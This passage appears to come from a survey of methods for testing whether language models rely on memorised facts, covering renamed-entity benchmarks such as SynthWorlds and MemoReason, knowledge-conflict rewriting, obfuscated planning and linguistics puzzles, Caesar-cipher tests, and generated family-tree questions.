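| 2 in the suburbs | 3 in the suburbs | Must be at least 1 |

The new document reads: "Metrovale became a city in 1871. The University of Metrovale, which took that name in 1883, has 5 campuses, 2 downtown and 3 in the suburbs. Caleb Ardent, who taught computer science there, shared the 2011 Tessary Prize in Physics." The answer to "How many years passed between the first two events?" changes from 16 to 12. A program that picked each replacement separately could name the university after a different city, or give it five campuses but locations for only three.

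Metrovale and Caleb Ardent are example names from *SynthWorlds*, a benchmark by Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), who warn against replacements that hint at the original. "Torioka", for instance, would still suggest a Japanese city if it replaced Tokyo.

A description can identify someone even after the name has been replaced well. In the example document, a model could work out that Caleb Ardent is Hinton, because few computer scientists have shared a major physics prize. The annotators of *MemoReason*, a benchmark by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), made identifying phrases like "the greatest sprinter" less specific where they could.

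Some models can often identify a company in financial news even after its name is removed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked company names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements in news about large American companies, then asked models to pick the company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%, while a smaller open model did so in only 32%.

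Software that finds names automatically also misses some. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes removing names from training text to stop a model from learning facts about them, and estimates that 10% to 13% of the mentions remained.

Removing too much detail can also lower scores. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades less well from anonymised financial texts than from the originals. The masking had removed names and numbers that a reader needs to interpret the rest. Knowledge of what later happened to the companies did not explain the difference. A lower score on an anonymised document is therefore weak evidence of memorisation by itself.

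### How SynthWorlds builds its two versions

SynthWorlds avoids the problem of finding every name by starting from a database instead of a finished text. The process has five steps.

1. **Sample the facts.** A program starts from popular Wikipedia subjects and follows their links through Wikidata for 11 rounds. It keeps a densely connected part of the result. Each fact has the form subject, relation, object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver".
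2. **Rename.** A language model receives each entity's type and proposes a new name. Names that other names contain come first. Once Vancouver has become Metronis, the model can rename George Vancouver, the explorer, as Altheon Metronis. All dates move forward by 39 years, which preserves their order and the gaps between them.
3. **Write the invented documents.** A language model turns the renamed facts about each entity into an encyclopedia article.
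4. **Map them back.** The model tags each name with its database number, and then swaps in the real name that belongs to that number.
5. **Check the pairs.** Programs discard any pair whose wording differs too much or whose tags don't match.

The invented article comes first because a model writing about Austria might mention Vienna even if the supplied facts did not. It knows nothing about an invented country, so it has to stick to the facts it was given. Gu and colleagues also left out populations and physical measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify a mountain as Everest even if its name were changed.

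In one pair, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974. As an odd side effect, the date shift moves an award that Silverberg received in 2004 to 2043.

As a last check, the team told a model that each invented article described something real under changed names and asked it to guess the original. They deleted every article whose original it guessed correctly. This is a strict test for that model, though a stronger model might identify more of the originals.

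The paper's statistics table lists 6,290 documents in each version of the finished collection. The introduction gives 6,920, apparently with two digits swapped. Building the collection cost $372 in model fees, about half of it for the guessing check. Two researchers compared 28 articles with their 798 source facts and found no contradictions. But the conversion is not perfect. In one of the paper's examples from the real version, the question is when the French historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to change back.

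### What SynthWorlds measures

Gu and colleagues call the familiarity gap between the two versions the "knowledge advantage gap". With P for the model's score, it is

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

The first task has 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts from different documents. In one, the model must name the man after whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named. The invented version replaces Reynolds with Derek Veylan. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

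In the second task, the model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. The score is the percentage of 1,000 page pairs for which it succeeds. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the range of gaps across all models with published results (four models for the questions and six for navigation).

| Task and setting | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Range of gaps |
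|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 21.4 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 25.4 |
| Questions, repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 16.2 |
| Questions, documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −2.0 |
| Navigation, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 15.4 to 31.0 |
| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 9.1 to 21.7 |

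Without documents, models score close to zero on the invented version, because nobody could know where Derek Veylan was born. This shows that the new names prevent models from answering with parametric knowledge. On the real version, models can get about a fifth of the score from memory.

When the model had to search for the documents, much of the gap came from the search system. With a single search, the top five results included 56% of the needed documents when names were real and 45% when they were invented. The search system uses a language model to index the collection, so unfamiliar names may have hindered it too. Searching several times, with reasoning between searches, reduced the gap. For OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, it also lowered the scores with real names, because the models had trouble with the required format.

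In the supplied-document setting, the model received ten documents, including all the ones it needed and some irrelevant ones. The gap reversed, and all four models did better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts were distracting the models from the text.

In navigation, the gap persisted even when the model could read each page, probably because a page's text does not show what lies behind its links. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that Ghent's page leads towards Brussels. GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one thing it had not yet read about in 48% of its steps when it could see only links, and in 35% when it could also read the pages. Whether this knowledge is an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the test. It is useful in an assistant meant to search Wikipedia, but the real-name score is a poor guide to how well the assistant would search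 a company's internal files.

### MemoReason: rewriting real articles

Tighidet and colleagues collected 100 existing documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, and attached 12 questions to each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 marked the names, numbers and dates, and drafted the rules, questions and answers. Fifteen people then checked its work, which took about two hours per document. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes.

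Claude wrote a pool of invented names for each document. Its instructions required names that English speakers could pronounce, that were not small edits of real ones, and that suited their owners. For example, a left-wing party could not have a name that suggested the right. The team searched Wikipedia and the web to confirm that the names did not already exist.

Numbers and dates came from a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. For the Toronto example, the solver would have to make the total equal the downtown and suburban campus figures combined, and put three years in the right order. The team kept most values near the originals to avoid implausible ones, such as a person living to 800. It produced ten fictitious versions of each document, giving 12,000 question-and-answer pairs.

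The questions require the model to find a stated fact, calculate, reason about dates or draw some other inference. Each type includes questions whose answer changes between the two versions of the document, questions whose answer stays the same and questions the text does not answer. In the Metrovale document, for example, the number of years between the first two events changes from 16 to 12, while the answer to whether the university took its name before the prize stays the same. The text does not give the number of students, so the model should reply that it cannot tell.

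All nine models tested scored lower on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, a gap of 3.37 points. The overall gaps ranged from 1.34 points for a Gemma model to 5.31 for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model.

The paper's abstract instead highlights a drop of up to 15.7%. That figure is for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question, inferences whose answers changed. It is based on 100 original questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points. The same model's overall gap was 2.83 points.

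The overall figures combine types of question with different results. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models' scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and every drop was statistically significant. Where the answer stayed the same, results ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models had a significant drop. Scores on questions with no answer in the text showed no consistent pattern.

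If unfamiliar names only made a document harder to read, scores should also have fallen clearly on the questions with unchanged answers. The larger drop on changed answers suggests that memory was helping with the originals. But mistakes in the answer key could produce a similar pattern. If an annotator missed one mention of a date or wrote the wrong formula, the expected answer would be wrong only in the fictitious version. The team corrected 15 subtly faulty questions found in one audit, about 1.4% of the set at the time. The score gaps are a few points, so even a small number of remaining errors would matter.

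The team replaced names and numbers separately for three models to see which mattered more, using only questions whose answers stayed the same. New names alone lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.8 points, and new numbers and dates alone lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's by 4.5 points. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. The team also found no clear relationship between that model's loss of accuracy and how common the documents' original names were in its training data.

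### Why wrong answers rarely repeat the real fact

A model that recognised Metrovale as Toronto might answer "16" from memory instead of subtracting the new dates. Tighidet and colleagues looked for such answers among the models' failures on questions whose answers had changed. They reported rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for reasoning questions.

These rates probably understate how often it happened. For a follow-up experiment, an appendix says the team calculated a rate for each question and then averaged across questions, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. The main results fit the same method. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.01% across 300 questions means its per-question rates sum to about six. With ten versions of each question, anywhere from 6 to 60 of its 325 wrong answers (2% to 19%) could have been repeated answers, so most of its mistakes were something else even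 at the top of that range.

Removing the real names can't be the main explanation, even though those names may prompt the model to recall the original facts. When the team kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, the published rates were still between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models it tested.

A more likely reason is that the answer to a reasoning question is often something no one would have written down. A model may have learned two dates without ever seeing the number of years between them. It is also given the new dates and instructed to use only the document.

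In one of the paper's examples, a document says that a country called Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and formed its current system of government in 1949, and the question asks how many years passed in between. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The original country is recognisably France, where the liberation of 1944 and the Fifth Republic of 1958 are 14 years apart, so the model made an ordinary mistake rather than reciting the French answer.

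Memory can still raise scores on the original document. A model trained on French history can easily identify the event each sentence describes, and may detect when it has misread a date. It loses that help in the fictitious version, so it makes ordinary mistakes more often. This would explain why scores are lower and remembered answers are rare, though the experiments do not establish it.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

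When given the documents, models scored higher with invented names than with real ones in SynthWorlds, but lower in MemoReason. The choice of models cannot explain this difference, because both papers report results for the same two gpt-oss models. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored 9.2 points higher with invented names in SynthWorlds and 3.4 points lower in MemoReason.

The studies also differ in how much reasoning they asked for. Gu and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, while Tighidet and colleagues asked only for an answer and set the gpt-oss models to low reasoning effort. But more effort did not close the gap when the MemoReason team tried it on gpt-oss-20b. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at both medium and high.

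The source of the text is a more promising explanation. MemoReason's real version is the published article, which a model may have seen many times in training. In SynthWorlds, both versions are newly written, so even the real one is new to the model, although it describes things the model knows about. MemoReason's gap may therefore partly reflect memory of the passage itself.

MemoReason turns real articles into invented ones, while SynthWorlds does the reverse. In both cases, models did worse on the version that had gone through an extra round of replacement. Replacement can produce awkward text. In the Velanthor document, the Fifth Republic becomes the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", which the text then describes as a semi-presidential system. The new name also loses the clue that a Fourth Republic came before it.

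Real names can also make a SynthWorlds question ambiguous. One question asks what year the screenwriter of a *Star Trek* episode (Harlan Ellison) was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The expected answer is 1971, but Ellison also won that award in 1968. A model that remembers the 1968 win has two plausible answers, while in the version with invented names it can only use the document. MemoReason has less of this problem because its questions come from articles that largely agree with what models have learned.

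Scoring may add to the difference. SynthWorlds compares words, so a model that calls William I of Germany "Kaiser Wilhelm" would lose credit even though it identified the right man. An invented person has no alternative names for the model to remember. MemoReason instead uses another language model to accept answers with the same meaning.

Changed numbers are another possible explanation, since MemoReason alters all kinds of quantities, while the only numbers SynthWorlds shifts are dates. But they can't explain everything, because scores on MemoReason also fell for inference questions that involve no arithmetic.

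Ambiguous questions and the direction of editing seem the most likely causes of the gap, but nobody has tested them directly. One test would be to write the invented versions of MemoReason's documents first and then restore the real names. If the gap disappeared, unfamiliar names would not be the cause of the lower scores.

### Replacing only some of the facts

If an author changes Toronto's founding date to 1871 but keeps the city's name, the document contradicts what a model has learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds: between the text and the model's memory, between passages in the text, and within the model's own knowledge. Full replacement avoids a direct conflict with memory as long as the model does not recognise the original. Partial replacement can cause both conflicts with memory and contradictions within the text.

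Tighidet and colleagues tested this by replacing between 10% and 90% of the names, numbers and dates, chosen at random, while keeping the rules satisfied. Six of the seven models were least accurate when 50% or 80% of the items had been replaced, and scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when all of them had been. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.88% at 80% replacement and 92.30% at 100%. These gains are small and could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a partly changed document contains conflicting information as well as unfamiliar information.

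Earlier experiments measured how often models stuck to the remembered answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) uses a memorisation ratio:

M = p(original) ÷ (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of questions on which the model gives the real-world answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it gives the new answer from the text. If a model gives the original answer to 10% of questions, the substitute to 40% and something else to the rest, M is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The ratio ignores other wrong answers, so a model can score well on M while getting most questions wrong.

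Results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models in a 2021 study kept the remembered fact 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage, while models in a 2024 study followed fluent passages written to support the new answer 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The number of passages also seems to matter, since the 2022 study found ratios below 3.6% on one dataset for a system trained to read several passages at once.

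The type of fact also mattered, at least for the small question-answering models of 2021. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) found that models tended to accept a new person or place but to keep an original number or date. When the replacement was of the wrong type, with a word where a number belonged, they gave the original answer at least 83% of the time, so a mismatched replacement can make a model answer from memory.

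### LastingBench: contradicting the leaked answer

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately create knowledge conflicts to repair existing benchmarks whose questions come with long supporting documents. They rewrite only the passages that contain the answer.

The system first looks for leaks by giving each question to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It flags the question if the model can answer without the documents, fails after a harmless rewording, or gives the original answer to a question reworded to contradict it. It flagged 61% to 81% of the questions in four benchmarks.

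Those figures are too high to treat as contamination rates. A model may answer without the documents by using knowledge stored in its parameters, and it may fail a reworded question because its answers vary. Rewording can also raise accuracy, as it did for Microsoft's Phi-4, which went from 63% to 80% on the 2WikiMQA benchmark.

For each flagged question, the system prompts the reasoning model to answer it and quote its evidence, then uses the quotes to find the passages they came from. It checks that these passages are enough to answer the question. A model then generates a plausible false answer and rewrites the passages to support it, without changing unrelated details.

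The system makes several rewrites and chooses between them using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It picks the rewrite with the highest value of

PPL(question) − PPL(question | rewritten passage)

A high value from the formula means the passage makes the question's wording easier to predict, which could happen just because the two share many words. Fang and colleagues say a higher value means a stronger contradiction of the model's knowledge, but the formula does not measure this, because it contains neither the old answer nor the new one.

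Scores mostly fell on the rewritten benchmarks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o dropped from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3 from 72% to 42%. On MuSiQue, which was designed to be harder to answer without the documents, some models dropped and others improved. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 23% to 33%.

The team also tried a simpler version on HotpotQA, in which the model chose a random new answer and rewrote the evidence to match. Average accuracy across the ten models compared was 60% on the original questions, 45% after random rewriting and 41% after the full method. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurred without the search for a strong contradiction.

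Random rewriting also changes the answer, so a memorised answer would be wrong there too. The comparison shows that the extra step adds little, but not how much of the drop came from memorisation. Some of the drop may come from damaged documents, because the system rewrites only the passages it finds, and a long document contradicts itself if the old answer remains elsewhere. Rewriting the same passages while keeping the original answer would help to measure any damage from the rewriting.

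Fang and colleagues also trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMQA. The models fitted the rewritten version less closely, which the team takes as a sign that it is harder to memorise. This protection is limited, because a model trained on the rewritten questions for long enough can still learn the new answers.

Because the real names stay in place, the rewritten questions test whether a model will answer from a document rather than from memory. Doing so is useful when the document is more up to date than the model, but it is not always wise. In the paper's example, the rewriting changes "Dubai" to "Mars", which a careful human reader might also reject.

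## Disguising a language or a set of rules

A document about an invented city still uses ordinary English, so a model can draw on what it has learned about English words. Obfuscation removes some of that help by making a language, notation or set of labels unfamiliar, while still letting a solver reach the answer by the same steps.

Altering a problem's rules, unlike disguising its symbols, changes the calculation needed to solve it. If ten new symbols replace the digits 0 to 9, the answer to 27 + 62 is still 89, written in those symbols. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of keeping the digits but doing the sum in base 9, which makes the answer 100. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so 7 + 2 leaves 0 and carries 1, and the next column does the same. A lower score in base 9 could simply mean that the new calculation is harder.

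### Planning puzzles under new names

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. The solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and cannot pick up a block that has another on top of it. In 2023 the benchmark PlanBench added an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "is on top of" becomes "craves". The prompt states all the rules under the new names, so the same moves solve the puzzle.

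The first chat models to take this test scored close to zero. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) compared several later models on 300 four-block puzzles. They included QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model, both of which are reasoning models that write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Ordinary names (%) | Mystery names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 2 |
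| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 |

The choice of new names strongly affects the score. The team wrote 14 more sets, and QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. It did worst when the names suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close", or came from a single other setting, such as gardening. Those names have misleading meanings that the model has to ignore, so a score from one set of names partly measures how misleading that set is.

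Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ-32B's internal representations changed as it reasoned. Its representation of a word like "attack" gradually grew more similar to its representations of other names for the same action. When the team inserted these later representations near the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%. Some of the original drop therefore seems to come from difficulty learning what the words mean, rather than difficulty planning the moves.

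One disguised version of Blocksworld used random strings instead of words. QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld, which also disguises the original problem. Obfuscated tests can leak into training data like any others, so their authors should generate new names for each release.

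Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless strings. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% with no names changed, 47.5% with half changed and 40.0% with all changed. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same, so harder planning cannot explain the drop. The drop amounts to 11 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. The model failed by writing moves in the wrong form or moves that the rules did not allow, never by refusing to answer.

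Newer models' performance drops much less when names are disguised. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks from eight types of planning problem, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and then replaced every name with a random string. The latest results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

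| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks. The random strings don't affect it because it doesn't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of the obfuscated tasks, but it needed much more reasoning than with ordinary names.

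Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised problem types from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others. This suggests that recognition does not explain its high score, because it should then have lost more on the types it did not recognise.

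### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks. They asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They call these tasks "counterfactual". *Executable Counterfactuals* objects to this term because the model only has to apply a stated rule, whereas counterfactual reasoning can also require inferring something hidden from an outcome.

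Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function,

y = f_w(x)

where x is the question, w is the set of conditions and y is the answer. In the earlier example, x is 27 + 62. Changing w from base 10 to base 9 changes y from 89 to 100, so a memorised answer to the ordinary sum is wrong.

A model might fail because it misread or ignored the new rule. To check for this, the researchers also asked a much easier question under the same rule. In base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. A model that understands the base will answer that 10 comes after 8. If a model passes this check but gets the sums wrong, it cannot apply the rule reliably even though it understands it.

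In 2023, GPT-4 and the other models usually passed the check but did worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples reduced its drop but did not eliminate it. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Base 16 is unlikely to be easier, since it needs six extra digits, so the models had probably just had more practice with it.

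Altered rules can still make a task harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. The solver may also use a longer method. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints newer models' answers to Wu and colleagues' addition prompt, including 66 + 50 in base 7. One method is to add directly in base 7. The right-hand digits add to 6 and the left-hand digits to 14 (one seven and four), so the answer is 146. Another is to convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, add them to get 83, and convert that back to 146. The second method uses ordinary addition but requires three conversions, each of which could go wrong.

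Comparing problems of the same length can help show why a model does worse in an unfamiliar base. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses 50 additions and 50 multiplications at each length from one to ten digits, in both base 7 and base 10, and collects 32 answers to each problem. A gap in accuracy between the bases that widens with length would suggest that errors build up over the steps, while a gap that is already large for one-digit problems would suggest that the model is not following the rules of base 7.

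### How LingOly-TOO rewrites a language

Disguising a natural language takes more care than renaming the moves in a puzzle. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The student works out the grammar from these examples and uses it to translate new ones. A model that already knows the language can translate them without working out the grammar.

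The team obfuscated each problem in five steps.

1. **Remove the clues.** An annotator replaced the language's name with "Language X" and deleted cultural or geographical details that a solver did not need.
2. **Divide the words into units.** Experts identified the letters and letter combinations that stand for single sounds, so that "sh", for example, could move as one unit.
3. **Write the swapping rules.** For each problem, they listed which units had to stay fixed, which could swap freely and which had to move together. They kept names of people, gods and sacred places, along with any borrowed words that could help a solver get started.
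4. **Generate the versions.** A program picked up to six allowed swaps at random and applied each to both the problem and its answers.
5. **Check the results.** Two team members with olympiad experience reviewed the problems. Two medallists from the international competition then examined a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

A problem about Turkish shows why the third step needs an expert. The Turkish ending for "without" changes to suit the last vowel of the word it attaches to. It is "-siz" after e or i, so "ev" (house) becomes "evsiz", and "-suz" after o or u, so "toz" (dust) becomes "tozsuz". Two other pairs of vowels have their own forms. Speakers make e and i with the tongue forward and the lips unrounded, and o and u with the tongue back and the lips rounded, so the vowel in the ending resembles the one before it.

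The table shows a good swap and a bad one, with the consonants left alone for simplicity.

| Meaning | Original | Swap e with o and i with u | Swap only i with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a house | evsiz | ovsuz | evsuz |
| Without dust | tozsuz | tezsiz | tozsiz |

The good swap moves the two pairs together, so o still goes with "-suz" and e with "-siz". The bad swap splits them, so e goes with "-suz" and o with "-siz", and the solver can no longer use the similarity between the vowels to predict the ending for a word that the examples do not cover. Khouja and colleagues warn that splitting the pairs could make the problem unsolvable.

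Such restrictions also limit the number of possible versions. Suppose a problem uses the sounds p, t and k and their voiced partners b, d and g. If each sound has to stay with its partner, there are 3! = 6 arrangements, counting the original. If the solver only needs to tell the voiced sounds from the voiceless ones, each group can be rearranged separately, giving 3! × 3! = 36. Some of the olympiad problems allow fewer than six new versions. The finished benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions, 1,005 of them original and 5,990 obfuscated.

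### Language knowledge and leaked questions

Khouja and colleagues gave credit only for exact answers. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but the top score on the obfuscated ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the obfuscated problems from 0.30 to 0.44. None of the 15 model versions tested is newer than 2025, so current models may score higher than 0.48.

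To see how much models could do from memory, the researchers removed the example translations and other information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original sub-questions correctly, compared with 2% of the obfuscated ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. Some correct answers were guesses at digits or yes-or-no questions. Excluding short answers that are easy to guess, GPT-4o scored 7% and 1%. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

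A model could translate that sentence because it had seen the olympiad problem or because it had learned Welsh. Five problems from the 2025 competition help separate these explanations. The organisers had not published them when the team ran its test, so the models could not have memorised the answers. All four models still scored lower on the obfuscated versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning fell from 25% to 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 25% to 15%, GPT-4o from 16% to 9% and o3-mini from 10% to 8%.

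Knowledge of the languages could explain those drops, but leaked questions cannot. A model may have learned a language's vocabulary and grammar from other texts, and the swapped letters make that knowledge hard to use. The main results also fit this explanation. Obfuscation lowered scores by 57 to 59 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian problems, and on the two hardest levels the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. Still, five problems are very few, and the obfuscated text might also have been harder to work with.

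Khouja and colleagues measured that last effect in a trial with 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Half received an original problem and half an obfuscated one, chosen from six easy problems in languages such as Warlpiri and Kabyle. The average score was 21.70% on the originals and 16.00% on the obfuscated versions. The evidence for a difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.041 in one analysis and 0.059 in another that accounted for which problem each person received. Most participants would not have known the languages anyway, so the strange look of the text probably lowered their scores. Those given obfuscated problems also tended to give up sooner.

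The paper is inconsistent about how models compared with people on the same six problems. In the main text, the average drop is 8.6 points across models and 5.8 for reasoning models, which is about the same as for people. In an appendix, the average drop is 12.84 points, from 27.83% to 15.00%, possibly because the appendix covers a different set of models. If the main text is right, unfamiliar text could account for the whole drop in reasoning models on these problems. The same conclusion would not follow for the Japanese problem, because models know far more Japanese than Warlpiri.

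### Caesar ciphers

A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "rakibo" becomes "udnler". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposes it as a test on which contamination gives no advantage. A program can encode any text, including nonsense, with any of 25 shifts, so new questions and their answers take almost no effort to generate. Because each question needs the same simple operation, the test should stay equally difficult from one release to the next.

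The test used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of random nonsense words, with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Models had to encode and decode the texts without running any programs. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in December 2024 with the simplest prompt.

| Task | Shift 3 (%) | Shift 6 (%) | Shift 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode to English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Encode English words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
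| Decode to nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encode nonsense words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Most of the smaller open models got nothing right. GPT-4o often gave the right method but failed to carry it out. When the researchers asked for a table of letter replacements, the table was always correct, but the final text was usually wrong except for English words with a shift of 3. When they asked for a program, the program gave the right answer every time they ran it, even where the model's own answer was wrong.

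Reasoning models had trouble too. QwQ-32B often ran out of space when decoding nonsense words, because it kept reconsidering answers that were not English. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The output of one attempt ended in "copthz" instead of "coptzh".

Musawi and Lu attribute the better results with a shift of 3 to contamination, because that shift is the most common online. If they are right, this weakens their claim that contamination gives no advantage on the test. A developer can still train a model on more puzzles of the same kind, as with other puzzles generated by a program.

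The failures are probably out of date. AFP reported in October 2026 that people had used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, some centuries old. A fixed shift is much simpler, so those models would probably handle it. The tasks differ somewhat, because a codebreaker can tell that a solution is right when the message is readable, and nonsense words don't allow that check. A codebreaker can also run programs. If Musawi and Lu had allowed that, even GPT-4o would have done well, because the programs it wrote were correct.

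### Whether odd spelling is the problem

A model's tokenizer splits text into pieces that are common in ordinary writing, so it may split an obfuscated word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. A lower score could then come from trouble reading the word, even if the model can reason well and never relied on memory.

The cipher results give this objection some support. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes listed the right letters one by one but then put them together wrongly, as you might expect from a system that does not normally read or write letter by letter.

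Khouja and colleagues tested the objection with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. They ran the problems with normal tokens, with dashes between the letters, and with each letter as its own token. They reasoned that if unusual tokens were causing the drop, splitting the words into single letters should help.

| How the model received the words | Original (%) | Obfuscated (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
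| Normal tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Neither change raised the scores, which the team takes as evidence against the objection. But the model may read single letters no better than unusual pieces, and it also produced more unusable answers in these formats. The gap shrank too, which could mean that both versions had become equally hard to read, or that the dashes and single letters stopped the model from recognising words it knew in the original language. The scores are too low to distinguish between these explanations.

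The larger drops for widely spoken languages are ambiguous in the same way. A model has learned more about those languages, and its tokens also fit their normal spelling better, so swapping the letters removes both advantages.

Tests that use ordinary words provide better evidence against the objection. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by 61 points when familiar English words such as "attack" and "craves" replaced the usual Blocksworld terms. In PutnamGAP, garbled variable names lowered scores only slightly more than misleading mathematical words did. Scores can therefore drop without odd spelling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss on planning tasks full of random strings also shows that a strong model can cope with such text, although those tasks only require it to tell names apart. A linguistics problem requires the model to find patterns inside the words, where the division into tokens could matter more.

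Researchers could test this more directly by inventing a language and writing the same problems in two spellings, one that splits into common tokens and one that does not. No model would have been trained on the language, so a difference in scores could not come from one spelling hiding what the model had learned about it.

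## Generating invented facts, documents and puzzles

Renamed, rewritten and disguised questions all keep something of the original, such as the plot of a novel or the plan of a proof. Benchmark authors can avoid this by creating questions from scratch. A program generates invented facts or a puzzle, computes the answers and then produces the text. But these questions have no familiar version, so the author cannot calculate a familiarity gap as SynthWorlds does with its paired worlds.

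### From a family tree to a question

A small family tree shows the steps.

1. **Sample a structure.** A program creates a mother, Ada Tarn, and two children, Ivo and Lena. It gives Ivo a daughter, Cora, and Lena a son, Piers.
2. **Define the relations.** One person's sister is a different, female person with the same mother. A person's son is their male child.
3. **Fill in a question.** The template "Who is the [relation] of the [relation] of [name]?" becomes "Who is the son of the sister of Ivo Tarn?"
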